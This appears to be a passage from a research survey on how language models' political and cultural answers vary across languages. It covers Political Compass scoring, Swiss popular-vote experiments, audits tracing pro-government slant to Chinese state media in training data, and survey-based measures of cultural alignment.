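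Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, list the points for every answer. The first statement holds that globalisation should serve humanity before multinational companies. Strongly disagreeing earns 7 economic points, disagreeing 5, agreeing 0 and strongly agreeing −2. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither:

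economic score = (sum of economic points)/8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social points)/19.5 + 2.41

Switching from "agree" to "disagree" on the globalisation statement moves the economic score 0.63 points to the right, and switching from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" adds only another 0.25. Economic statements weigh more than social ones because there are fewer of them. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one, so a few unstable economic answers can noticeably shift a model's position.

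A score can also reflect a habit in how questions are answered rather than an opinion. This table shows the scores that the reconstructed formula gives for three ways of answering without reading the statements.

| Way of answering | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Agree" every time | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| "Strongly disagree" every time | 0.0 | −4.4 |

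A model that is poor at Slovenian and guesses would appear moderate, while one that tends to agree with any Slovenian statement would appear mildly authoritarian.

Voting advice applications work differently. They ask voters about policy proposals and compare the answers with those of parties or candidates. On Switzerland's Smartvote, "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used these numbers to measure how far models agree with Swiss politicians:

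agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference/100²)

Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to two questions, and a politician answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The differences are 25 and 75, the mean of their squares is 3,125, and the agreement is 69 out of 100.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two languages if it measures the same thing in the same way in both. People with the same opinions should then get the same score in either language.

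A model's answers to a political questionnaire can differ between languages because a translated word has a different political meaning. In the invented statement "The country needs a more liberal government," an American would usually understand "liberal" as left of centre, but the French word *libéral* usually suggests free markets and a smaller state. Someone who wants higher taxes and more public services might agree in English and disagree in French without having changed their mind. If a model did the same, a researcher who looked only at the scores would mistake the difference for a political shift.

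The answer options can also distort comparisons between languages. If "strongly disagree" sounds harsher in one language than in another, respondents may choose it less often in that language, even when they understand every statement the same way.

Psychologists usually test for invariance with statistical models that need many respondents. A handful of chatbots is too few, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues instead asked whether the questionnaire leads to the same conclusions when its language or wording changes.

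### The same test in English, Spanish and French

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a fuller version of the study published later in 2026, gave the Political Compass to five models in the test's official English, Spanish and French versions. It sent each statement separately, so that one answer couldn't influence the next, and ran the whole test four times at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the average scores.

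| Model | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

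Every model scored on the economic left in every language, and only GPT-3.5 in French fell outside the libertarian half of the chart. GPT-3.5 scored 4.78 points further right in French than in English, about the difference that switching seven of its 18 economic answers between "agree" and "disagree" would make. Its social score in French barely varied between runs, so its answers weren't random. A greater tendency to agree in French could explain part of the shift, since agreeing with every statement also produces a score further right and more authoritarian than its English one.

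The order of the models changed between languages. Of the ten pairs that five models form, four reversed on each axis between English and Spanish. Between English and French, four reversed on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking was almost no help in predicting the other two.

All four economic reversals in Spanish involve one model, Mistral, which went from furthest right to furthest left. In English, the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of each other on the economic axis, and GPT-4o and Mistral were equally close on the social axis. The order of models this close together can change from one run to the next. The reversals are a good reason to distrust fine rankings, but not all of them reflect a real change in a model's answers.

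### What survives a change of wording

To check whether poor official translations had caused these differences, the researchers compared all 62 Spanish statements with the English originals before looking at any answers, and flagged ten (16% of the test) for changes in meaning. Those ten produced 17% of the movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, so they mattered only slightly more than the other statements.

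A stronger check was to retranslate the whole English test with DeepL, a translation program, which changed the wording of 55 statements in Spanish. With the official translations, 13 of the 30 shifts between languages had been clear enough not to depend on a few particular statements. Of those 13, 12 were still clear and went in the same direction with the new translations.

Paraphrasing had a larger effect. The researchers used DeepL to translate each language version into German and back, which changed most of the statements in all three languages. The table shows some of the shifts from English under each version of the test.

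| Shift from English | Official version | New translation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, economic, French | 4.78 | 5.63 | 2.59 |
| GPT-3.5, social, French | 4.18 | 3.49 | 3.82 |
| GPT-5.2, economic, French | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Mistral Large, social, French | −2.04 | −2.27 | −1.67 |
| GPT-3.5, economic, Spanish | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, economic, Spanish | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |

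The French shifts in the table keep their direction when the questions are paraphrased, but the Spanish economic shifts don't. GPT-3.5's move to the right disappears, and Qwen, which had seemed the most stable model, moves clearly to the left. Four of the five models were clearly further left in Spanish than in English with the paraphrases, compared with only Mistral with the official wording.

Much of this change may come from the English side of the comparison. Paraphrasing the English statements moved four models between 0.91 and 2.47 points to the right, so their Spanish answers would look more left-wing by comparison even if they hadn't changed. Switching from English to Spanish with the official wording moved the models by only 0.80 points on average. The paraphrased tests ran in separate sessions, and translating a statement into German and back can distort it, so these numbers don't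 isolate the effect of wording. Still, a one-point shift in Spanish is too small to attribute to language with any confidence.

Answers to a second questionnaire, from the website IDRlabs, also differed between languages, but in other ways. GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral were further left on economics in Spanish, and GPT-3.5's shift to the right did not recur. IDRlabs has no official scoring for these two axes, so the researchers devised their own.

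Assigning the model a political identity also changes the result. In the earlier version of their study, Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged scores over six roles, one neutral and five from Argentine politics, such as *peronista* and *libertario*. On average, Qwen's scores shifted in Spanish and Mistral's didn't. With the neutral role alone, both versions of the study found that Mistral's scores shifted and Qwen's didn't.

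Under every version of the test, therefore, language can change a model's score, and the models generally fall on the libertarian left of the Political Compass. Claims about individual models need more support. GPT-3.5's large shift in French holds up under both new translations and paraphrases, but a claim that Qwen is unaffected by language does not.

### Swiss popular votes in four languages

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals several times a year, and the government explains each one in a booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler gave the booklet texts for 48 votes between March 2021 and March 2026 to nine models and told them to answer only yes or no. The main comparison used the short summary of each proposal and left out Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused to answer 98% of the questions in German.

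| Model | Yes in German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
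| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 votes, while Mistral did so on only half of them. Only Llama and Mistral had statistically significant differences between languages, and Llama approved nearly everything when asked in Italian.

Mistral's rise from 17% yes in German to 82% in Romansh is partly due to missing answers. It gave no usable answer to 42% of the Romansh questions, or about 20 of the 48, and the 82% comes from saying yes to about 23 of the remaining 28. If the missing answers count as no, the Romansh share falls to 48%, which is still almost three times the German share, where Mistral said yes to eight proposals. Some of the missing answers may not have been refusals, because Barmettler also put ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies in this category.

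The consistency figures ignore missing answers, so Mistral's 50% may be too high, because its gaps in Romansh left fewer answers that could conflict. Grok and Qwen have the same score, but Grok answers no to almost every question. Even if its answers in the four languages were unrelated, all four would match about 61% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a model that answers yes half the time.

GPT-5.4 may instead have been consistent because it memorized the vote results from its training text, since those results would be the same in every language. Its answers in German matched the result of the popular vote 97.9% of the time. Barmettler tested for memorization by comparing accuracy on votes before and after the models' release dates, and found no significant drop. However, Command A and Llama, the two models with published figures, each had only eight votes after release, and the test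 can't rule out memorization in GPT-5.4.

The models didn't reproduce the real differences between Switzerland's language regions. A model's German and French answers were no more likely to differ on proposals that divided German-speaking and French-speaking cantons than on other proposals, although 48 votes are too few to detect a moderate link. The vote titles stayed in German in all four versions, which may have made the answers more alike.

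### Why other studies disagree

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, found that language had a large effect on models' political positions. They gave 15 models machine translations of the Political Compass test in up to 33 languages. They also gave the test in English and told the models to answer as citizens of 50 different countries. They then measured how far each model's positions lay from their common centre. The average distance was 3.15 points when the language changed and 1.24 points when the assigned nationality changed.

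Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the official versions of the questionnaire in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions around each statement. Social scores differed significantly in between 16 of the 91 language pairs, for the smallest Qwen 3 model, and 53, for the larger Aya Expanse model.

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found little difference in models' political opinions between languages. They tested models on 239 statements from European voting advice applications, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Overall, no language differed significantly from English. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian. The researchers then trained two of the models on English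 party manifestos to give more left-wing or right-wing answers, and the answers moved by similar amounts in all five languages. This is better evidence that the models' opinions are shared across languages than the lack of differences alone.

The choice of languages explains part of the conflict. Weeber and colleagues used five Western European languages with plenty of training text. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, answers departed most from the usual libertarian-left position in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian. Some of these departures may occur because the models understand the language poorly, since random answers score near the centre. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave no usable answer to at least 29% of the statements in Russian, compared with under 1% in English. In Helwe and colleagues' test, every model strongly disagreed with every statement in Thai, which suggests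 a fault in the translation, but the formula would turn those answers into a firmly libertarian score.

The choice of languages can't be the whole explanation, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues found clear differences among three of the same five languages. Both studies also tested GPT-3.5. But their questions differed. The Political Compass has only 18 economic statements, many about broad principles, so a few changed answers can move the score a long way. Weeber and colleagues averaged over many more statements, most about specific policies.

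They also removed unstable models, keeping only the six of 15 that passed at least half of the checks for consistent answers to reworded questions. A model that changes its answer when a question is reworded will probably also change it when the question is translated, so this filter excluded many of the models most likely to show a language effect. The filter suits a study of stable opinions, but it leaves out models that people use.

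The studies also use different statistical tests. Weeber and colleagues' model-by-model test treats the answers in each language as separate samples, even though the statements are the same, which makes small differences hard to detect. Gurgurov and colleagues seem to have compared the 11 scores from their 11 sets of instructions. Those scores vary little because the statements never change, so even a small difference between languages counts as significant. The uncertainty is much larger when it is based on variation between statements. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which also used 62 statements per language, reports 95% intervals for the average stance of −2.07 to −0.04 in English and −1.11 to 0.79 in French, which overlap considerably.

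Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' main test of five models, GPT-3.5 moved 2.13 points to the right in Spanish and Mistral moved 1.72 points to the left, while the average shift for all five was 0.05 points.

### Forced choices and free writing

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) argues that multiple-choice tests limit what a model can express and don't resemble real use. Few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". A model may also recognise the test and answer differently. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, cite earlier work in which models changed their answers when they had to pick an option, and again when they could write freely. Without a forced choice, a model may decline to take a position or argue for several.

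Barmettler's results extend the objection, because the Smartvote questionnaire didn't predict even another kind of forced choice. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, but on the popular votes five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict which parties it agreed with on the votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a link. One possible reason for the difference is that left-wing parties often recommend change, which some models tend to reject. Grok and Mistral rejected most proposals in German, whether progressive or conservative.

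Weeber and colleagues found closer agreement between forced-choice answers and free writing. They asked their two retrained models to write opinionated summaries on four policy issues. The versions trained towards the left wrote the most left-wing texts, and those trained towards the right wrote the least left-wing. This shows that a large change made through forced choices can carry over to free writing, but not that a difference of one or two points between languages would.

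Defenders of questionnaires reply that fixed questions allow exact comparison. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the format gives a consistent basis for comparing millions of answers, which would be impractical with essays. Helwe and colleagues forced models to choose an answer so that they could measure the influence of language more reliably. Fixed questions also let researchers trace a shift to particular statements. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, for example, found that five statements accounted for 57% of the shift in economic position between English and Spanish.

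This reply is convincing for comparisons within one language. Comparisons across languages are exact only if the statements mean the same thing in each, and paraphrasing alone shifted some models' scores by more than two points. A questionnaire is therefore most useful for finding individual statements that a model answers differently depending on the language. Researchers can then check the translations of those statements and ask the model to write about the same subjects in both languages.

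## Experiments and audits that trace slant to training data

A chatbot may write more warmly about China in Chinese than in English because of its training text, its developer's adjustments or a mismatch between the prompts. Any of these would produce the same gap, so comparing answers isn't enough to identify the cause.

The cleanest test of the cause would be to train two copies of a commercial model, identical except that one never saw any government-controlled text, and compare their answers. Outsiders can't do this, because training is very expensive and developers keep their data and methods secret. Waight and colleagues instead ran six studies, each testing one link between government media and chatbot answers. They accept that every result has other possible explanations, but argue that state media influence best explains all six.

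Their China studies concern state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or selects. They used 530,694 articles that, by their estimate, Chinese newspapers printed on the central government's instructions, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

### Official wording in an open dataset

Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, an open collection of training text drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with the state-coordinated articles, using a standard measure of shared wording:

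similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are lists of how often each five-word sequence occurs in the two documents. If each document has 100 different sequences and they share 20, the similarity is 20/(√100 × √100) = 0.2, the lowest value that counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

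About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24.0% matched, depending on the name. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate. A model trained on this dataset would therefore learn about Chinese politics from text with far more official wording than the Chinese text as a whole.

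The paper also reports that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio is uneven because it compares copied text found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, and most had passages in common with a state-coordinated article but did not reprint it. Official phrases had evidently spread across the Chinese web. A match doesn't mean a page supports the government, since a critical article that quotes an official speech at length could also match. The study also doesn't show which companies trained their models on such pages.

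### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Language models memorise a small part of their training text, especially passages that occur often. Waight and colleagues used this memorisation to look for traces of state-coordinated media in commercial models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 that were typical of the other text. They then gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's ending with the real one.

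The comparison score is the number of characters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one ending into the other, divided by the length of the longer ending. If two 15-character endings differ in three characters, the score is 0.2. The researchers counted a phrase as memorised if the score was below 0.4. By this rule, the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as high a share as for ordinary web phrases. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the rate for state-coordinated phrases fell by about half.

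A model might complete an official slogan because the ending is predictable, so the researchers checked how many different endings each opening had in a sample of web text. Only one ending appeared for 44% of the ordinary phrases and 6% of the official ones, so the official phrases were harder to guess. Some models could also continue longer passages. Given the first half of a Xinhua news agency report on an interest rate cut in May 2015, Claude Opus supplied the new rates in nearly the original words.

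This is good evidence that the companies' training data included official text. It doesn't show how much there was. It also doesn't show whether the text changed the slant of the models' answers, since a model can memorise a slogan without its other answers leaning the same way.

### Further training on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pre-training Llama 2, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, on Chinese documents. Its original training data contained very little Chinese. The researchers trained three versions, each on a different set of texts, and saved each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000.

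| Text set | How the researchers chose it | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | Articles that newspapers printed on government instructions | No, China is a democratic country |
| Non-scripted state-controlled news | Matched to the scripted news by broad topic, year and length | No, the system is a hybrid |
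| General web text | Random CulturaX documents, matched by length, without those that resembled state-coordinated media | Yes, under Communist Party leadership |

Isolating the effect of the scripting requires more than a comparison between the scripted version and the original model. Any Chinese text might make the model more favourable to China, because people writing in Chinese may view the country more warmly than people writing in English. The general web text shows how large that effect is. News might also have its own effect, through its subjects or formal style. The non-scripted articles cover similar subjects and also come from state-controlled newspapers, so a further difference between the two news sets points to the scripting.

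Waight and colleagues then taught every version to answer questions, using the same set of mostly English examples. They asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to China than the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model already gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. All three text sets raised this share, scripted news the most and general web text the least. Answers about other countries changed much less.

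The effect spread to other languages in proportion to how much of their writing they share with simplified Chinese. It was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese, which uses many Chinese characters, and then Korean. English answers also became more favourable to China, but by less than the Chinese ones. If official text in Chinese affects Chinese answers most, audits of commercial models that learned from such text should find a gap between their Chinese and English answers.

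This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because the researchers changed the text and kept the rest of the training the same. It shows the direction of the effect much better than its size. The scripted news came in one block at the end of Llama 2's pre-training, and recent training text tends to influence a model more. In a commercial model, such text would be a small part of a huge mixture.

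The comparison between the two kinds of news is also imperfect. The researchers matched articles on broad categories such as "business and finance" or "local politics", so the scripted set may still have contained more about leaders and Party meetings, which could explain part of its larger effect.

Post-training can also weaken the effect. When the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, the scripted news had less effect on the Chinese answers. Models that get more of their post-training in Chinese may therefore show a smaller slant than this experiment suggests. The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

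### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

If commercial models have learned from official text in the same way, they should be more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. The blind test of GPT-3.5 described earlier fits this prediction. Human raters found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, but only about half the time on control questions. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a method afterwards to suit the result.

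Most raters chose the Chinese answer on some control questions and the English answer on others, a split that the average doesn't show. Chinese prompts therefore seem to have changed GPT-3.5's tone about other subjects in both directions.

A model judge then compared answers from four models to a larger set of questions about six countries. On China, it chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. For Russia and North Korea, the figures ranged from 53.5% to 77.8%. Waight and colleagues note that the gap was wider in each company's larger model. This fits their explanation, because larger models memorise more of their training text. But the comparison covers only two pairs of models, and many other differences between them could be responsible.

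The researchers repeated the test with questions from real users, to check that their wording hadn't created the gap. They used 822 queries from WildChat and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. Because all the queries mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, this test has no controls of its own and relies on those in the earlier one. The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat opened with a prompt about Chinese politics.

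### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media is the cause, other countries with controlled media should show the same pattern. To test this, Waight and colleagues needed languages spoken mostly in one country. Spanish wouldn't work, because a model's Spanish training text comes from many countries with different media. They chose countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the official language live, such as Sweden, Thailand and Türkiye. After excluding languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, they had 37 countries.

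For each country, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about 134 questions on the country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. A model judge chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its national language was the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest media, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern was similar with other measures of media freedom. It mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, so the cause isn't simply that some languages produce more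 favourable answers on every subject. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially in the Claude models, which often avoid judging politicians.

The sample for this correlation is 37 countries, no matter how many questions the researchers asked about each. The six countries with the freest press are Sweden, Estonia, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Lithuania. The six with the least free are India, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. These groups also differ in wealth, history and how much their citizens publish online, and any of these could affect what a model learns. The state media explanation predicts this result, but the result alone would be weak evidence of a cause.

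In a side test, the researchers looked for the same mechanism in a subject with little connection to state propaganda, the age at which children should be vaccinated. They asked three models about vaccine doses in 56 languages without naming a country, then examined the doses for which a country's official timing differs from the American one. GPT-4o gave the country's own timing an estimated 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and 16.8% if 98% did. Official text in a language can therefore affect answers on other subjects. But the American schedule had a much stronger influence, and the models gave the American timing for 51% to 69% of these doses.

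### Other explanations for the gap

Ordinary writing in Chinese probably explains part of the gap in commercial models, since general web text also made Llama 2 more favourable to China. It is hard to say how much of that effect is independent of the state. People in China write under censorship, which removes criticism from the web. The researchers' filter also catches only close copying, so a blog post that repeated an official argument in new words would have stayed in the general set.

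The English answers may also be part of the cause. If English text is especially harsh about Turkmenistan, a neutral answer in Turkmen will look favourable by comparison. Waight and colleagues checked for this by repeating the 37-country audit with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern remained, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language. They didn't report a similar check for the main audit on China, where the concern is equally serious.

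Developers' adjustments are another possible cause, and their effect could combine with that of state media. Post-training done mainly in English may correct less of the slant from Chinese training text. The smaller effect after question-answering training in Chinese is consistent with this explanation.

Regulation is a more direct explanation for how Chinese models answer, as Pan and Xu argued in their study of refusals. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, the judge rated DeepSeek's answer as more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. Official text in shared web data can't easily explain a gap that large in both languages. The argument about training data is more convincing for American models, whose developers have no legal duty to satisfy the Chinese government.

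Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they identified only some of the text that the Chinese state influences, so their estimate of 1.64% is probably too low. Their training experiment may overstate the effect of such text, because it used scripted news, which is more tightly controlled than most state-influenced text. They also don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The commercial models in the paper are now old, although Waight and colleagues have rerun some tests on newer ones.

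They add that a company could close the gap without removing the influence, for example by having its chatbot translate every question into English before answering. An audit that compares languages would then find no gap, even if official text still affected the answers in both languages.

A more direct test would be to train a small model from scratch twice, once on ordinary web text and once on the same text without the passages that match state media. This would show how much state media affects the model when it makes up a realistic share of the training data. The study of factual knowledge in Persian took a similar approach.

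### Differences between two Chinese scripts

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) compared answers to the same Chinese prompts in simplified and traditional characters. They use "censorship bias" to mean the effect of training a model on text that censors, or writers who fear them, have altered or reduced. More of the simplified text was written under China's censorship, so the bias should be stronger there. Because both sets of prompts are in Chinese, a general difference between Chinese and English can't explain a gap between the answers.

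Researchers asked seven American models to "Tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They sent each prompt ten times in simplified Chinese and ten times in traditional Chinese. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in simplified Chinese described their music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. Its answer in traditional Chinese described camps and accused the government of genocide.

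To compare thousands of answers, the team trained a classifier, CensorshipDetector, to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. It did this almost perfectly, but it could have been relying on each site's house style. The team therefore tested it on news, where it labelled 93% of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored, for an overall accuracy of 91%. This shows that it learned something that applies beyond encyclopedias, although state media and the *New York Times* differ in style and vocabulary as well as in censorship.

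For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models, the classifier labelled significantly more answers as censored in simplified Chinese than in traditional Chinese. Llama showed the same difference on the ordinary nouns, so its result may reflect how people write in each script rather than censorship. That leaves three of the seven models with a difference specific to sensitive subjects. For the two Claude models, the classifier instead labelled almost none of the simplified Chinese answers as censored, but a substantial share of the traditional Chinese ones.

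Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, because they also used three other measures. One was how opinionated the answers were. Four models gave significantly more neutral answers in simplified characters, possibly because censorship had removed opinions from their training text. Another measure was refusals, for which they counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence. Six models showed such a difference, but four of them refused more often in traditional characters, which is hard to attribute to censored text. The study used four measures and did not correct for multiple tests, which weakens its finding that every model is biased.

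The paper acknowledges that it can't prove a cause without knowing the training data. Models also learn from different amounts of text in each script, and the people who use the two scripts differ in culture as well as in exposure to censorship. Control nouns such as "table" help with these problems, but they can't reveal differences in how Taiwanese and mainland writers discuss politics.

Comparing scripts can also miss some of the influence of official text, because that influence can spread from one script to the other, as it did with Llama 2. An effect that is equal in both scripts cancels out in the comparison, so a model that shows no gap may still have learned from censored text.

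## Measuring cultural bias with surveys, knowledge tests and free writing

Besides shaping a model's politics, training text carries assumptions about how to greet a neighbour, whom to consult before marrying and what counts as rude. Researchers look for such assumptions with surveys, knowledge tests and free writing, and "culture" means something different in each. In survey comparisons, a country's culture is its people's average answers, or the spread of their answers, to questions about God, work or abortion. In knowledge tests, it is what residents know about local life, such as what people eat at a certain festival. In studies of free writing, it is habits of expression, such as which names a story gives its characters or how bluntly a chatbot criticises an essay. A model could know every festival dish in Indonesia and still give an Indonesian student advice that assumes American customs.

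### Country, language and culture

Many studies use the prompt language as a stand-in for culture, but one language can cover many countries. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared models' Spanish answers with surveys from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, and their Arabic answers with surveys from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. When a prompt named no country, they compared the model's answers with the pooled responses of everyone interviewed in that language. Suppose 80% of people in one Spanish-speaking country approve of something, 50% in a second and 20% in a third. A model that matches the pooled figure of 50% is accurate only for the second country.

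The same problem appears in real data from Arabic speakers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate behaviours such as kissing or reading a newspaper were in various situations. Algerians and Saudis filled in the same Arabic questionnaire but gave different ratings. The researchers asked four recent models to predict each country's average ratings, and none reproduced the difference, in English or Arabic.

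A country can also contain several languages. The Canadian comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues uses only people interviewed in French, a minority of Canadians. And a national average hides differences between, say, a student in Casablanca and a farmer in the Atlas Mountains.

### Turning survey answers into a distance

The World Values Survey has interviewed people in many countries about their values, in several waves. Wedgwood and colleagues took 101 questions from the 2017–2022 wave and measured how far each model's answer lay from the answers people had given. If the options had a natural order, they spread them evenly from 0 to 1 and used the Wasserstein distance. When a model gives a single answer, this comes down to

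distance = Σ pᵢ |xᵢ − r|.

Here xᵢ is the position of option i, pᵢ is the share of people who chose it, and r is the position of the model's answer. The following data on the importance of religion in an imaginary country are invented.

| Answer | Position | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 0 | 50% |
| Rather important | ⅓ | 30% |
| Not very important | ⅔ | 15% |
| Not at all important | 1 | 5% |

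Suppose a model answers "not very important" in English and "rather important" in the country's own language. The English distance is 0.50 × ⅔ + 0.30 × ⅓ + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × ⅓ = 0.45. The local-language distance is 0.50 × ⅓ + 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × ⅓ + 0.05 × ⅔ = 0.25. Switching to the local language brings the model's answer 0.20 closer to the answers of the country's people. Wedgwood and colleagues call this reduction in distance directional alignment.

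No answer to this question can have a distance below 0.25, because the people surveyed disagree and the model gives only one answer. "Very important" would also score 0.25, so the distance doesn't show which answer the model gave. Published distances therefore combine a model's errors with disagreement among the people surveyed, and changes in distance are easier to interpret than the distances themselves.

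Measures like this also treat each question separately, which *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tries to address. Suppose half of a country's people are religious and oppose divorce, and the other half are neither. A model that simulates 100 of its citizens could get both averages right but have the non-religious half oppose divorce instead.

### Cultural dimensions and maps

The survey developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede combines answers to 24 questions into scores on six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism and power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power. Some researchers ask a model the same questions and calculate its scores with the formulas designed for people.

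Those formulas may not suit a model. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I worry a lot" and "I am usually calm". People who agree with one statement tend to disagree with its opposite (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but the models tended to agree with both or disagree with both (+0.61 to +0.81). A model's high collectivism score could reflect the same tendency to agree.

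The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Researchers calculate a country's position on each axis as a weighted sum of its survey answers, with weights chosen to make the sums differ most between countries. They can apply the same weights to a model's answers to see which countries are nearby.

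Later studies followed the approach of two early projects. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues released GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. When they asked a model how someone from a particular country would answer, it sometimes gave stereotyped reasons. In 2024, Tao and colleagues gave ten survey questions to five GPT models and found that all five answered much like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They suggested that the training data caused this. Naming a country in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of its people for some countries but not for others.

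Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test in English with 12 models, including Chinese ones and AceGPT, a model made for Arabic speakers. The ten models that answered enough questions to appear on the map were all in the self-expression half, including the Chinese ones. Cautious models are most likely to refuse the questions that best separate cultures. AceGPT refused to say how proud it was of its nationality, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, so neither model has a position on the map.

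### Does a local language bring local answers?

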